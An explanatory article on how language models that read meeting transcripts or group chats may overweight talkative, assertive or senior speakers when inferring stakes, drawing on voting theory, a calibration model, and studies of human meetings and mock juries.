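# Overweighting dominant speakers when language models infer a group's preferences

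## What it means to overweight a speaker

A language model that reads a meeting transcript or group chat and reports what the group wants has to judge how much each person cares. People who talk a lot, repeat themselves, sound certain or hold senior posts stand out more in the text. A model overweights a dominant speaker (someone who does a disproportionate share of the talking or presses a view with unusual force) when these cues lead it to overestimate how much that person has at stake, and so to give them too much say in the group's decision.

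Suppose three colleagues have to choose between Monday and Thursday for a weekly meeting. Ben does 60% of the talking and repeatedly suggests Monday. Ana does 30% and mildly prefers Monday. Chloe does 10% and says once that she would rather have Thursday because she must collect her son on Mondays. Each of them also privately rates how much the choice matters on a common scale from 0 to 10.

| | Talk share | Prefers | Private stake |
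|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 60% | Monday | 2 |
| Ana | 30% | Monday | 1 |
| Chloe | 10% | Thursday | 9 |

Weighting each person by how much they talked gives Monday, 90 to 10. Counting each person equally also gives Monday, 2 to 1. Adding up the stakes gives Thursday, 9 to 3. Thursday would win on stakes as long as Chloe's was above 3, assuming all three people reported theirs honestly.

### Preferences and stakes

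A person's preference is the option they would choose. Their stake is how much they gain or lose depending on the group's choice. Ben and Ana have the same preference but different stakes. Private stakes, like the numbers in the table, are recorded outside the conversation and are the standard for checking estimates.

The idea of a stake comes from voting theory. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, treat a stake as a single number for how much a voter can gain or lose relative to other voters. With two options, the natural measure is the difference between the voter's utilities for them, but with three it is unclear whether someone with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 has more at stake than someone with 1, 0 and 0. In their example, a referendum proposes taller buildings with affordable flats. Ten per cent of residents are renters at risk of losing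 their homes, who gain 100 each if the proposal passes, and the other 90% are homeowners, who gain 1 each if it fails. The proposal loses nine to one, although passing it would produce more than ten times the total welfare of rejecting it. Flanigan and colleagues also show that rough estimates of stakes help. If the estimates are right to within some factor, the guarantee on how far the winner can fall short of the best option worsens only by that factor.

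*The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* (Azrieli, 2015) represents each person's preference and stake as one signed number. A value of 17 means that the person prefers option A and would pay 17 to get it, while −3.5 means that the person would pay 3.5 to get option B. The sign of the sum over everyone shows which option does more good in total. If positive values favor Monday, the three colleagues' values are 2, 1 and −9, which sum to −6.

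Willingness to pay is only one way to define a stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power over a decision should be proportional to stakes, by which they mean effects on a person's interests, broadly understood. They add that feeling strongly about an issue does not normally entitle anyone to more power. If Ben badly wanted Monday but the choice of day had little effect on his life, he might have a high stake by Azrieli's definition and a low one by theirs.

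Some philosophers reject stake weighting. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes Niko Kolodny's view that a procedure which gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say, then argues that people can relate as equals even if their votes are unequal, when their stakes are too. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat equal votes as a special case that is right when stakes are roughly equal. Stakes are also hard to measure. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) notes that they can be multidimensional, uncertain or impossible to compare across people, and Chloe's 9 outweighs Ben's 2 only if both used the scale in the same way. These are real difficulties for the total of 9 to 3, but they don't justify the total of 90 to 10, because equal votes would give Ben a third of the say, well short of 60%.

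### The four cues

Talk share is one speaker's fraction of the words, turns or speaking time in a conversation. The unit can change how speakers rank, since a person who sends many one-word replies has a large share of the turns but a small share of the words. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), an experiment in which groups of three allocated money to charity, measures unequal participation as the variance in the number of turns within a group. This variance shows how unevenly the turns were distributed but doesn't identify who dominated the conversation.

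Repetition is restating a preference or a reason without adding to it. Ben's fourth mention of Monday is repetition, but it also raises his talk share, so researchers who want to separate the two have to keep the length of his contribution constant. Assertiveness is wording that expresses certainty or insistence, such as "it has to be Monday". The hedged version would be "Monday might be easier".

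Job title is a different sort of cue because a model may get it from an attendee list rather than from anything a person says. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses titles as a sign of authority. In one test case, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models while an engineer asks to continue it, and the correct answer is to follow the chief executive. Yang, Zhu and colleagues describe this fixed hierarchy as a parameter of their benchmark, not a recommendation. Authority may well entitle a manager to pick the meeting day, but it doesn't measure what she gains or loses by the choice.

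### Questions of fact

The colleagues might also disagree about whether the large room is free on Mondays. That question has a right answer, so Ben's word on it should count according to how reliable he is. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, describe the best rule for such cases, which weights each member's opinion by competence and checks whether the total on one side passes a threshold. The published version of Azrieli's paper, *The price of 'one person, one vote'* (2018), studies stakes and quality of information as two separate differences between voters, and gives the weight for information as a log likelihood ratio. For a person who is right with probability *p* whichever answer is true, the weight is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

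If Ben handles the room bookings and is right 90% of the time, his weight is about 2.2. If Ana and Chloe are each right 60% of the time, their weights are about 0.4 each. Ben's answer should outweigh theirs combined, 2.2 to 0.8, if all three people's mistakes are independent and both answers were equally likely at the start.

None of this applies to the choice of day, where Ben's weight is still 2. Chloe's 9 also doesn't make her better informed about the room. Someone who is only guessing about a fact gets zero weight on it, however much they stand to lose.

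Conversations mix factual claims with preferences. When Ben remarks that Monday is the quietest day, he makes a factual claim, and if Ana believes him, she may come to want Monday more. This influence is legitimate, but it works through Ana's preference and adds nothing to Ben's own stake. Confidence could be a fair sign of knowledge but a poor sign of need, so an experiment in which a model defers to a confident speaker about a fact doesn't show what the model would infer about that speaker's stake.

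### Estimates, statements, decisions and summaries

A model may use the same transcript to estimate each person's stake, state the group's preference, make a decision or write a summary. Bias in one of these outputs does not prove bias in another.

Overweighting is easiest to misjudge in summaries. A summary that gives Ben 60% of its lines may accurately record a meeting in which he did 60% of the talking, and a reader who notices the single line about Chloe's son can still choose Thursday. A model could also write an evenly balanced summary and then overweight Ben by booking Monday.

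A true statement of a group's preference can still omit something important. *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models match the views of communities, asks the model to pick the option that best fits a group's preference in one task and to assign probabilities to the options in another. For the three colleagues, a perfect count of preferences would put two thirds on Monday and one third on Thursday, but would leave out the 9.

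Some systems only estimate preferences. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses Bayesian inference to estimate each party's preferences from their numerical offers and signals in their wording, assuming that everyone speaks sincerely. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) had models bargain with each other and found that they formed a reasonable picture of what the other side wanted but largely failed to use it. By the middle of a negotiation, buyers with information about the partner were identifying the partner's most important attributes with an accuracy above 0.7. Yet the final price depended only weakly on how much the two sides cared about price, and strongly on the first price that either side proposed.

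Yang and colleagues report a similar separation in a task about competing instructions. They separately scored whether a model selected the right requests and whether it carried out the requests it should have selected. Qwen3-4B-IT, a small open-weight model, scored 83.8 on selection and 57.9 on execution, while Grok-3-Mini scored 68.2 and 88.4. Neither score concerns stakes, but the execution scores alone would wrongly suggest that Grok-3-Mini was better at judging whose request should win.

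### Overweighting as a slope in the errors

A speaker's error is the estimated stake minus the private stake. We can plot this error against talk share for many speakers from many conversations. The fitted line is flat if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that they give each cue as much weight as its real relation to stakes warrants. An upward slope means that the model overweights talk, and a downward slope means that it discounts talk too heavily.

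The flat line follows from the definition of calibration. A calibrated estimate equals the average private stake among all speakers whose transcripts the model cannot distinguish, so the errors within each such set of speakers average zero. Talk share is visible in the transcript, so the speakers with a 60% share are a collection of these sets, and by the law of iterated expectations their errors average zero too. The same is true for any other share. The argument also applies to repetition, assertiveness or job title, as long as the model has access to the cue.

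It is not enough to show that a model's estimates rise with talk share. The slopes add up:

slope of the estimate = slope of the private stake + slope of the error

In a hypothetical company, each extra ten percentage points of talk share in meetings goes with a private stake half a point higher. A model whose estimates of stake rise by 0.5 points per ten points of talk share is calibrated. A model whose estimates rise by 0.8 overweights talk by 0.3, and one whose estimates rise by only 0.2 underweights it. All three give higher estimates for people who talk more. If talk had no relation to stakes, any rise would be overweighting, so whether a model overweights talk depends on how strong that relation is among real people.

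Suppose a model divides the three colleagues' 12 points of stake in proportion to how much each one talked. It gives Ben 7.2, Ana 3.6 and Chloe 1.2, with errors of +5.2, +2.6 and −7.8. A line fitted to those errors rises by about 2.5 points of stake for every ten percentage points of talk share. That slope is steep, but three people in one meeting are too few to establish a bias, because Chloe may be an unusual case.

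A higher estimate for a speaker who talks more shows overweighting only if the increase exceeds what the relation between talking and caring in ordinary conversations would justify. Suppose a researcher keeps Ben's private stake fixed and writes two transcripts, one in which he talks briefly and one in which he talks at length. Even a calibrated model could give a higher estimate for the second, because it cannot see the private stake, and if people who talk at length usually care more, the extra talk is evidence of a higher stake. Calibration therefore depends on the population of conversations, so a model whose weights suit project meetings could overweight talk in a family chat.

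A calibrated estimate also depends on the rest of the transcript. Once Chloe has mentioned her son, the estimate takes that reason into account, and her word count adds less information. Estimates can be inaccurate even when the line is flat. If talk and stakes were unrelated in some population with an average stake of 4, a model that gave everyone a 4 would pass the test but still be off by 5 points for Chloe.

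### Where models do this work

Meeting notes are the clearest example. *Speak for Me* (2026), a paper on models that take part in meetings, cites a recap system that writes summaries, highlights and action items. An action item such as "move the weekly meeting to Monday" is closer to a decision than to a record of the discussion.

Scheduling agents go further and choose the day themselves. In Yang and colleagues' scheduling test, the best of 26 models succeeded in 80.1% of cases. The test treats every required attendee's availability as a hard constraint, so Chloe's Monday collection would rule Monday out with nothing to weigh. The problem is harder when she could arrange an hour of childcare at some cost. Yang and colleagues define the general task as maximising a weighted sum of users' utilities, but they fix the weights in advance and leave inferring them to future work. They suggest that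 models without an explicit rule for conflicts may favour assertive wording or the dominant narrative, but their benchmark does not test this.

Group recommender systems, which suggest a film or a restaurant to several people at once, traditionally start from numerical ratings. If three people rate a film 4, 5 and 2, the average rule gives it 3.67, and the "least misery" rule, which counts only the lowest rating, gives it 2. In *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems*, Lubos, Felfernig and colleagues (2025) propose that language models infer preferences from free conversation and choose a suitable rule. They too warn that models might over-represent the more dominant opinions, and they too do not test this. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), a model chose the rule and people judged the results. The model's choices received the highest average fairness rating, 0.82 on a scale from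 −3 to 3, but the study found no overall effect of the rule on perceived fairness. These ratings measure how fair an outcome looks to people, not whether anyone estimated the stakes correctly.

A facilitator takes part while the group is still talking. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) gave its model the full transcript with names and times, and told it to make sure everyone was heard and to keep a scoreboard of pros and cons. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that groups with a model as facilitator produced nearly 60% more messages of agreement than groups without one, and had more than four times the odds of a unanimous vote. But a vote could also be unanimous if Chloe gave way and paid for the childcare. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested a facilitator in 462 live conversations among groups of three, and used message volume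 as a proxy for the quality of engagement in the open discussions. Message volume may be a reasonable proxy for engagement, but as a proxy for stakes it would put Ben first and Chloe last.

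## The case for reading talk as a sign of how much someone cares

Ben's 60% is a misleading measure of his stake, but one invented example doesn't show that talk is usually a poor sign of how much someone cares. Speaking takes time and can wear out colleagues' patience, and someone who presses a point too hard may lose goodwill they need later. A person with little to gain has little reason to accept these downsides, so people who speak more should, on average, have more at stake. If so, a model that ignored how much each person said would discard useful information.

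The cost also makes talk harder to fake than a plain statement. Anyone can type "this matters a lot to me" in a few seconds, while arguing for Thursday through a long meeting uses up time that could go to something else. (This protection would weaken if people knew that a model was counting their words, because extra talk would then buy influence.)

Cuttner, Hubert and Montagnes model a property developer who doesn't know how strongly residents oppose her project. If she relies only on her prior belief and is worried enough about lawsuits, she proposes a project that is too small. Local meetings let her learn how strongly residents oppose or support the project, and she can then change the plan.

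### The parallel with costly voting

Economists have studied a similar argument about elections. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a conjecture that when voting is voluntary, people's decisions to vote depend on how strongly they feel, so the results tend to favor the option with the greater total welfare. In *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, Krishna and Morgan (2012) prove a result of this kind for large two-candidate elections.

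In their model, each voter has a value *v*, which is how much better off they would be if their side won, and a burden *c* from voting, such as a long trip to the polls. A vote matters only if it decides the result, which happens with a small probability *P*. People therefore vote when *c* is less than *v* × *P*. If burdens are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that someone votes is *v* × *P*. Everyone on the same side has the same *P*, so a person with twice as much at stake is twice as likely to vote.

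Comparing the two sides takes another step. Let λ be the fraction of people who support A, and let *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub> be the average values on each side. Then

expected votes for A / expected votes for B = [λ*v*<sub>A</sub> / (1 − λ)*v*<sub>B</sub>] × [*P*<sub>A</sub> / *P*<sub>B</sub>]

The first bracket compares the total welfare at stake on each side. The second compares the chances of casting a decisive vote, which are higher for the side that expects fewer votes. If A offered more welfare but expected fewer votes, both brackets would be above 1, so A would have to expect more votes than B, which is a contradiction. The side with more welfare at stake therefore always expects more votes, and the probability that it wins approaches 1 as the electorate grows. In a large electorate, voting costs also no longer need to be evenly spread, because only people with costs close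 to zero still vote, and almost any smooth distribution is roughly even within that narrow range.

This would reverse the result of the housing referendum, which the renters lost despite having far more at stake. Krishna and Morgan's example has the same 90/10 split. If the minority's preferences are more than nine times as strong, its members turn out at more than nine times the majority's rate and win.

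In the published version, Krishna and Morgan (2015) qualify the result. They identify conditions on the distributions of values, costs and electorate sizes that guarantee it, and show that the other side can win when these conditions fail.

Turnout can also show which side has more at stake without showing how much more. In one example from the 2012 draft, voters are unsure how much of the population supports each side, and B's supporters have four times as much at stake as A's but turn out only about twice as often. Anyone who read turnout as proportional to stake would underestimate how much more B's supporters cared.

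### Where a meeting differs from an election

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the difficulty of voting is unrelated to a voter's preferences. In a meeting, speaking up is easy for a confident manager and hard for a new employee, so a manager may speak at length because it is easy, not because he has a lot at stake. Speaking can even be harder for people who have more at stake. If Chloe has to leave early to collect her son, that is both why she cares about the day and why she says so little about it.

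People also differ in how likely they are to change the outcome by speaking. A manager with a stake of 2 whose remark has a 50% chance of settling the matter expects to gain 1 by speaking. A junior colleague with a stake of 9 and a 10% chance expects to gain 0.9. The manager has slightly more reason to speak, although the colleague has far more at stake.

Krishna and Morgan's voters get one vote each, so their theorem is about who takes part, not how much each person says. It gives no direct reason to think that Ben's fourth mention of Monday reveals more than his first. The reasoning behind it does extend to repeated talk, since talking for longer takes more effort and a person with more at stake should be willing to make that effort. But that requires people to speak only to change the result, just as the model's voters vote only to change it. Real people also speak because they enjoy it,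 want to impress someone or can't bear a silence. And someone who cares a great deal may say nothing because a colleague has already made the point.

The small size of most meetings is less of a problem. When costs are evenly spread, the side with more at stake gets more votes on average in an electorate of any size, although in a small one it can easily lose by chance.

The decision rule matters more. Krishna and Morgan show that a two-thirds rule gives the welfare of a proposal's opponents four times the weight of its supporters'. The higher threshold doubles the weight, and it doubles again because opponents' votes are more likely to be decisive, so opponents turn out at a higher rate. People in many meetings seek unanimity, so a single objection can block a proposal. This gives an objector with a modest stake a strong reason to speak, while a supporter has very little reason to.

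People in a meeting can also suggest new options, whereas voters must choose among those on the ballot. In *Meetings with costly participation*, Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2000) build a model around this difference. Each person decides whether attending is worth the effort, and the outcome is a compromise among the favorite positions of those who come. Under fairly general conditions, people whose favorite position is close to the expected compromise stay away because attending would gain them little. (Their 2004 reply of the same name corrected an error in one example, and moderates still stayed away.) This supports reading attendance as a sign that someone has a stake in the outcome, but people who stay away may care too. As the population grows, the fraction who attend approaches zero because each extra person moves the compromise less. Many people with a lot to lose therefore stay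 home because enough others like them are going.

Turner and Weninger (2004), in *Meetings with costly participation*, tested these ideas on clam-fishing companies on the US Atlantic coast. They used the minutes of meetings about catch limits from 1990 to 1998, and had data on every firm in the fishery (69 in the first year and 54 in the last), including those that never came. Firms that preferred extreme policies were much more likely to take part than firms that preferred moderate ones. But larger, closer and more influential firms also took part more. Closer firms can attend more easily, and influential firms have a better chance of making a difference. The effect of size is harder to interpret, because a large firm has more money at stake but can also more easily spare someone for the day. Attendance in this fishery therefore reflected firms' preferences, but also how easily they could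 attend and whether they expected to be heard.

### Strength of opinion and speaking time

The closest test of the link between caring and talking is Shulman's (1966) master's thesis, *The Effects of Opinion Strength and Peer Group Support upon Discussion*. Shulman recruited 120 male students who had rated their opinions on 30 topics two to four months earlier. He formed 60 pairs in which one student held a strong opinion on a topic, such as highway speed limits, and the other mildly held the opposite opinion. Each pair talked until they reached a conclusion, while throat microphones recorded how long each student spoke.

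In 12 of the pairs, the students knew nothing about what their classmates thought, and the one with the strong opinion spoke more in 11. In the other 48 pairs, Shulman gave the students made-up figures for how many of 476 classmates agreed with each of them, and the one with the strong opinion spoke more in only 24, or half. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Average speaking time did not differ significantly between students with strong and mild opinions in either group, although this test used only one student from each pair and so had little statistical power. The students with strong opinions also spoke first in 39 of the 60 pairs, more often than expected by chance.

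Eleven out of twelve pairs is a striking result, and Shulman cites an earlier experiment by Carment (1961) in which almost twice as many students with strong opinions as with weak ones started the discussion and spoke most. But the link disappeared in the 48 pairs where students thought they knew how much support they had. Colleagues usually have some idea of who agrees with them, so a workplace meeting may be more like those 48 pairs than the other 12. Shulman also avoided emotional topics, and he measured how strong the students' opinions were, not how much they had at stake.

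A more recent study, the bachelor's thesis *Emotional involvement in group discussions* (Unterweger, 2022), found no significant correlation between students' emotional involvement and how much they took part. Groups of three or four students discussed online whether to build new student housing, a topic closer to their own interests. The study was small, so its null result can't rule out a moderate correlation.

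Even a clear correlation between talking and caring might not mean that people talk because they care. Sugiman (1993) studied 27 groups of four and found that speaking in the discussion affected how involved members stayed in the topic afterwards. If researchers ask people how much they care only after a meeting, the talking itself may have created the link they find. Recording private stakes beforehand, as Shulman did with opinions, avoids this problem.

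### How much weight talk deserves

A small model shows what an observer gains by using talk and how easily the gain disappears. Let *t* be how much someone talks, *s* their stake, *d* their habitual talkativeness, and *e* everything else, such as a bad connection:

*t* = *s* + *d* + *e*

Each quantity is a distance from the average, so a negative *d* means a quiet person. The three on the right are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are 1, 2 and 1. (Here *t* is an amount of talk instead of a talk share. Shares must add up to 100%, so one person's share can't rise without lowering someone else's.)

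The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of *t* is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The covariance of *s* and *t* is 1, because *s* is the only part of *t* that varies with *s*. For normal variables, the calibrated estimate of *s* is *t* times the covariance divided by the variance of *t*, which gives *t*/4. If someone talks 4 units more than average, then on average 1 unit comes from stake, 2 from habit and 1 from chance.

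The error of this estimate is

*t*/4 − *s* = −(3/4)*s* + (1/4)*d* + (1/4)*e*

To get the mean squared error, square each coefficient, multiply it by the matching variance and add:

(9/16 × 1) + (1/16 × 2) + (1/16 × 1) = 12/16 = 0.75

An observer who ignores talk has to assume everyone's stake is average, so the error is −*s* and its mean square is 1. Using talk correctly reduces the mean squared error by a quarter.

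Now suppose an observer forgets that some people are simply talkative. This observer believes that *t* = *s* + *e*, which has a variance of 2, and so estimates the stake as *t*/2. The actual error is

*t*/2 − *s* = −(1/2)*s* + (1/2)*d* + (1/2)*e*

and its mean square is (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 1) = 1. The whole gain has gone, although the observer, who leaves out the term for habit, expects an error of only 0.5.

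If a model gives talk a weight of *k*, its mean squared error is (1 − *k*)² + 3*k*², or 1 − 2*k* + 4*k*². The error is 1 when the model ignores talk (*k* = 0), falls to a minimum of 0.75 at *k* = 1/4, and rises back to 1 at *k* = 1/2. A model that gave talk one and a half times the best weight would therefore still have a lower error (0.81) than one that ignored it. A model that took talk at face value (*k* = 1) would have an error of 3.

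Ignoring talk also introduces bias. When *k* is 0, the line through the errors falls by 1/4 for each unit of talk, the same amount it rises when *k* is 1/2.

Even with the right weight, how much someone talks is a modest clue to their stake. If you pick two people at random from this population, the one who talked more has the higher stake two times out of three.

### What the disagreement is about

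The calibrated weight of 1/4 is the share of the variance in talk that comes from stake. People who trust talk as a signal and people who distrust it can accept the same algebra and still disagree about how large that share is among real speakers. Changing the variance of habitual talkativeness, while keeping the other two variances at 1, shows how much the weight depends on it.

| Variance of *d* | Calibrated weight | Error with that weight | Error with weight 1/2 |
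|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 0.90 | 2.50 |

The best argument for using talk is that every row gives it a nonzero weight. But in the last row, using talk can reduce the error by at most a tenth, and an observer who assumed the first row applied would have two and a half times the error of one who ignored talk.

Status and opportunity belong in *d* along with habit, since a person who chairs every meeting will talk more whatever the topic. *d* certainly varies between people. Rogers and Jones (1975), in *Effects of Dominance Tendencies on Floor Holding and Interruption Behavior*, studied 18 pairs working on a shared problem and found that the person with the more dominant personality held the floor more. An observer who has seen the same people in other meetings can estimate each person's *d* and subtract it.

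The model also assumes that stake and talkativeness are unrelated, much as Krishna and Morgan assume that costs are unrelated to preferences. If quieter people tend to have more at stake, talk deserves less weight. With a covariance of −0.5 between *s* and *d*, the calibrated weight falls from 1/4 to 1/6. With a covariance of −1 (a strong correlation of about −0.7), it falls to zero. A hospital ward where junior staff work the worst shifts and rarely speak in meetings could come close to that. A language model that read the transcript of a rota meeting there would then learn almost nothing about stakes from who talked most.

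## The case against, from research on human meetings

Studies of human meetings rarely record how much each participant has at stake, so they can't show directly how much of the variation in talk comes from differences in stakes. They do show that personality, status and opportunity strongly affect who talks, and that listeners give talkative people more credit than what they say deserves.

*Dominance as expressed and inferred through speaking time* (Schmid Mast, 2002) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies. It compared how much people convey dominance through speaking time with how much others infer it from speaking time. Listeners who infer more dominance than speakers convey are overweighting talk as a sign of dominance, much as a model can overweight it as a sign of how much a speaker has at stake.

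### Talk and perceived leadership

Dominant people talk more partly by interrupting others. In the pairs that Rogers and Jones studied, the more dominant person also attempted more interruptions relative to how long their partner spoke. Both people in a pair were working toward the same solution, so there is little reason to think the more dominant one had more at stake.

Groups also tend to treat their most talkative members as leaders. According to the "babble hypothesis", how much a person says matters more for this than how good it is. *Testing the Babble Hypothesis* (MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues, 2020) found that speaking time directly affected who emerged as leader, even after accounting for intelligence, personality and gender. *Speaking Time and Leadership* (MacLaren, 2021) adds that the people who emerge as leaders of informal groups speak the most but are not necessarily the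 most qualified.

*Signaling with babble* (2025), a follow-up led by Andrew Loignon, used a different task and recorded various types of conversation. Silicon Canals reports that 38 teams, with more than 190 members in total, took part in a simulated climb of Mount Everest. Again, people who spoke more looked, on average, more like leaders to their teammates.

All such studies have difficulty establishing the direction of cause. A group can make someone talk more by asking them questions or waiting for their answers, so airtime may reflect status that the group has already granted. MacLaren and colleagues used a two-stage statistical method to separate the effect of speaking from the traits and assigned roles that lead people to speak, but no such method can account for every unmeasured feature of a live conversation. An older experiment, Regula and Julian's *The Impact of Quality and Frequency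 of Task Contributions on Perceived Ability* (1973), avoided some of this difficulty by varying the contributions directly. It found that the quantity of a person's contributions, but not their quality, affected how much power people thought that person had to influence others.

MacLaren has also asked whether speaking time itself matters or only accompanies other behavior that does. In PsyPost's *New study finds people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* (2021), he suggests that this behavior could include interruptions, posture and changes in pitch. Transcripts don't record posture or pitch, so someone who judges leadership by word counts might be using a proxy for what people in the room responded to.

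Teammates who call the biggest talker the leader may also be right. In a group without an appointed leader, somebody has to suggest a plan and hand out tasks, which takes a lot of talking. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the leader had the most to gain.

### From talk to influence

Bottger (1984), in *Expertise and Air Time as Bases of Actual and Perceived Influence in Problem-Solving Groups*, compared how much influence members seemed to have on the group's answer with how much they actually had. Perceived influence was more closely related to air time, and actual influence to expertise. This is fairly reassuring about the decisions such groups make, since the experts did sway them, but someone who reads the discussion afterwards may misjudge whose view prevailed.

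Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why Do Dominant Personalities Attain Influence in Face-to-Face Groups?*, suggest that forceful people gain influence by appearing competent. In two studies of small task groups, teammates, outside observers and research staff rated people with more dominant personalities as more competent, even after the researchers controlled for actual ability. Dominant members did more of the things that make a person look competent, such as offering suggestions. If a colleague gives way to Ben on the meeting day because he seems capable, the colleague is wrongly treating his apparent competence as evidence of how much he needs that day.

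Repetition can also distort judgments of how many people hold a view. Weaver and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, ran six experiments and found that an opinion seems more widely shared when one person repeats it, even when people know that every statement came from the same speaker. They seem to have mistaken the opinion's familiarity for its popularity. It is easy to count heads with three colleagues in a room, but in a group chat of forty people, Ben's four messages about Monday could lead a reader to overestimate how many people agree with him, though not necessarily how much each of them cares.

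### Small groups and large ones

Whether a dominant speaker sways the rest may depend on the group's size. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, assigned 150 students to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Each group spent about 20 minutes discussing a journalism student who had plagiarized his final-year thesis. Before the discussion, participants ranked 13 issues by their importance to the case, such as the extent of the plagiarism and the student's reasons for cheating. Afterwards, they ranked the same issues according to what the group had said and agreed. Fay and colleagues measured influence by how closely two people's later rankings matched, after adjusting for their initial agreement.

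In groups of five, members agreed most with the people they had exchanged the most turns with. They agreed no more with the person who had spoken the most words than with the one who had spoken the fewest. In groups of ten, exchanging turns made no difference, and members agreed more with the top speaker than with the speaker who ranked fifth. The reported test statistics imply a partial eta squared of about 0.18 for the top speaker's advantage in groups of ten. (Partial eta squared is the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, and by convention 0.14 is already large.)

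The reason may be that discussion in the small groups was closer to a string of two-person exchanges, while people in the large groups made something more like short speeches to the whole table. In the transcripts of five-person groups, speakers interrupted 31% of turns, and the average turn was 16.8 words long. In groups of ten, they interrupted 25% of turns, and the average was 22 words.

Fay and colleagues then played the recordings to 100 people who had taken no part in the discussions. Each listener heard one group of five and one group of ten. After hearing the group of ten, they too agreed more with the top speaker than with the fifth-ranked one, but they showed no such difference after hearing the group of five. This experiment comes closest to what a language model does with a transcript, since the listeners were outsiders trying to work out what a group had thought important.

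But their agreement with the top speaker may not have been an error. The task was to rank issues by their place in the discussion, and someone who does much of the talking strongly influences which issues have a large place in it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people summarize a discussion than about how they infer preferences, and they don't show that anyone misjudged how much the quieter members cared.

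### Race and voice in mock juries

Researchers can't tell whether quiet people want something the conversation leaves out unless they know what each person wanted beforehand. Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg (2025), in *Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, had this information for hundreds of mock juries.

The recordings come from an experiment that other researchers ran in Phoenix, Arizona, between 1999 and 2001. They paid jury-eligible residents $35 each to take part. Each person learned about one of 15 cases against a company, all adapted from real ones. In one, a child had gone to hospital after swallowing allergy medicine. An earlier jury had supposedly found the company liable, so the participants only had to set punitive damages, the extra sum meant to punish the company and deter others. Participants first privately recorded their preferred punishment, in dollars or on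 a severity scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to juries of six. Each jury chose a foreperson and had up to 30 minutes to reach a unanimous decision.

Elder and colleagues obtained usable transcripts for 407 of the 550 juries. The tapes didn't label the speakers, so research assistants matched voices to jurors, partly by comparing the preferences they heard with those the jurors had written down. The finer analysis covers 767 people in the 147 juries where at least 80% of the words had an identified speaker. About 86% of all participants were white, 6% were Hispanic, 3% were Black and 5% belonged to other groups. The minority groups were too small to analyze separately, so Elder and colleagues pooled them as people of color.

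White jurors spoke 141 more words on average than jurors of color, a gap equal to 39% of what each juror would say if a typical discussion were split evenly. The regression behind this figure uses the logarithm of the word count, so its coefficient of 0.606 means that white jurors spoke about 1.8 times as much (e<sup>0.606</sup> ≈ 1.8), with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.4 to 2.5. At that rate, a single juror of color among five white jurors would speak about a tenth of the words instead of an even sixth. White jurors also spoke earlier in the discussion, and their last turn came four turns closer to the end.

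One possible explanation is a difference in preferences. Jurors of color privately favored punishments about $2 million higher than white jurors did, and white jurors more often had someone on the jury who shared their preference. A person without allies may prefer to keep quiet. To test this, Elder and colleagues controlled for each juror's preferred punishment, its distance from the jury's median, and the number of other jurors who shared it. The coefficient for race in the regression rose slightly instead of shrinking.

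| What the regression accounts for | Coefficient for white jurors | Ratio of words |
|---|---|---|
| Legal case and type of scale | 0.606 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus preferences | 0.640 | 1.9 |
| The same, plus foreperson and length of discussion | 0.459 | 1.6 |

The last row is hard to interpret because adjusting for the foreperson role may hide part of the gap. White jurors were more than twice as likely to become foreperson, and forepersons talk a lot. If juries tended to pick white jurors because of their race, then race affected who spoke partly through that role.

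The experiment assigned people to juries at random but could not assign their race, so it doesn't establish why the gap exists. Elder and colleagues report similar results when they control for education, income, age and gender. They suggest that people of color may hold back because they expect a mostly white group not to take up what they say, but say this idea needs more testing.

They also found no sign that the gap was smaller in juries with two or more people of color, but this result is imprecise. The estimated difference between the gaps in the two kinds of jury is −0.135 with a standard error of 0.286, so a fairly large difference in either direction would also fit the data.

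It is uncertain how far the results apply elsewhere, because the recordings are about 25 years old and come from one city. Elder and colleagues argue that the gap is probably larger in other settings, because a jury that must be unanimous has a reason to hear everyone. They also claim that little has changed since the recordings were made. They cite research that found Black respondents were as sensitive to an interviewer's race in the 2010s as decades earlier, but an interview is rather different from a jury deliberation.

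They also cite a study of real planning and zoning board meetings in Massachusetts by Einstein, Glick and Palmer (2019). White residents made up 80% of the adults in the towns studied but 95% of the people who spoke. Homeowners were overrepresented too. At such meetings, the developer in the model by Cuttner, Hubert and Montagnes would hear from an unrepresentative group of residents. Some of those who stayed silent may have had little to lose, but that would not be true of renters facing eviction.

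### Whose preferences the juries discussed

Speaking little would matter less if Chloe still got to say what she wanted. In the mock juries, Elder and colleagues found that jurors of color mentioned their own preferences less often than white jurors did. The difference shrinks and loses significance in a regression that controls for how often each juror mentioned any preference, including other people's. Jurors of color may therefore have said less about every possible punishment, including the one they preferred. Either way, someone reading the transcript can't find a preference that nobody stated.

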